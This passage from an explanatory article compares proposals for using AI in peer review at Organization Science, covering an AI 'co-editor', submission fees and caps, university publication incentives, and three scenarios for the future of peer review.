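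Thiel would give AI a larger role. A "co-editor" trained on the journal's published articles and its editors' priorities could show authors where a paper falls short and identify good ideas even when the prose is unfamiliar. Authors might have to discuss a planned paper with it first, and human editors would then invite full submissions of work that seemed suitable. Reviewers could also consult it.

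To deal with confidentiality, Thiel suggests that journals ask authors to consent to AI-assisted review. Most would probably agree, since so many use AI themselves. Some might not feel free to refuse a journal whose decisions could affect their careers.

Thiel sees mild support for this plan in the finding that AI-written reviews did not affect rejection rates. If uncontrolled use does no harm, a deliberate system might do some good. This support is weak, because equal rejection rates do not mean equally accurate decisions. The co-editor would also be trained on past articles, which got through a process that Thiel considers biased toward one style of writing, so it could learn the same bias.

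The proposals also divide the work between AI and people differently. Thiel would have AI help reviewers with literature and theory, leaving them more time for methods and the paper's integrity. The Task Force suggests AI could cover technical and design issues while people concentrate on judgment. The Task Force's division fits the evidence better, because AI reviewers have done best at finding errors that someone can check and worse at judging novelty. AI-written reviews at *Organization Science* also seem to lean toward theory already. Thiel's version would be safer if, as the essay suggests, the AI gave reviewers the papers it cited to read before reaching a verdict.

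### Fees, caps and university rewards

Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that journals consider submission fees that rise with the number of papers an author has under review. The first paper might be free or cheap, and the fourth much more expensive. The Task Force also raises the possibility of a yearly cap. At present, volunteers give their time to every paper that goes to review, and an author who submits many papers pays nothing for that time. *Organization Science*'s guidelines mention no submission fee, only an optional $3,000 charge to make an accepted article open access.

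The editors acknowledge that fees could hurt scholars with little money and penalize people who produce a lot of good work. They would want the fees to account for limited resources. Thiel fears that fees, like detection, would reinforce existing barriers to publication.

A fee or cap at one journal might also affect few people. The editors counted 6,957 submissions by 11,887 authors in about five years. Even if each paper had three authors, the average author would have submitted fewer than two papers (6,957 × 3 ÷ 11,887 ≈ 1.8). A small group may submit far more, which the editors could check. But authors who spread their papers across many journals would avoid the fee or cap unless the journals counted submissions together.

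Fewer submissions would probably have little effect on reviews, because editors already desk-reject most of the surplus before it reaches reviewers. Editors would have more time to read reports and guide authors, but reviewers would have little reason to write differently.

Gartenberg and colleagues think the pressure to submit comes from universities that count papers in listed journals. They compared 48 business schools whose output in such journals rose most after the UT Dallas list appeared in 2005 with 48 schools that had similar earlier records. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's submissions grew by about 0.1 more papers per school per month than the second group's, and the extra growth was in papers scoring 15% or more for AI text. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference fell to 0.067 and was significant only at the 10% level. The editors also call their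 measure of incentives noisy.

The Task Force wants universities to disclose publication bonuses and to have hiring and promotion committees read candidates' papers instead of counting them. It says counting persists because counts are easy for everyone involved to compare. A management scholar may struggle to judge an accounting paper, and the committees and provosts who review the promotion case next know the subject even less. Universities also worry that more subjective judgments would be unfair or expose them to lawsuits. The Task Force replies that counts will become a worse guide to quality as papers get easier to produce.

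These reforms would take years, and the evidence for them is about authors. Gartenberg and colleagues do not propose rewarding careful reviewing, although that would be a more direct way to change how reviewers spend their time.

### Three scenarios for peer review

Gartenberg and colleagues describe three ways in which peer review could develop. In one, the present trouble is temporary. Detection improves, editors keep rejecting weak AI-written papers, and authors eventually learn that submitting them isn't worthwhile. Authors will have less reason to stop if the papers are accepted elsewhere. The editors report that 1.9% of their 412 rejected papers with an AI score of 70% or more, only about eight papers, later appeared in some journal, compared with 0.8% of those below 15%. None of the heavily AI-written papers appeared in a selective journal.

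In a bleaker scenario, submissions keep rising until the best editors and reviewers withdraw, leaving AI systems to review AI-written papers. Gartenberg and colleagues think this may be the most likely outcome if journals and universities don't act.

In the hopeful scenario, researchers use AI to ask better questions and carry out studies that were previously impossible. The Task Force imagines researchers finishing papers in one year that once took 15. Gartenberg and colleagues consider this the hardest path, because journals and universities would have to change what they reward.
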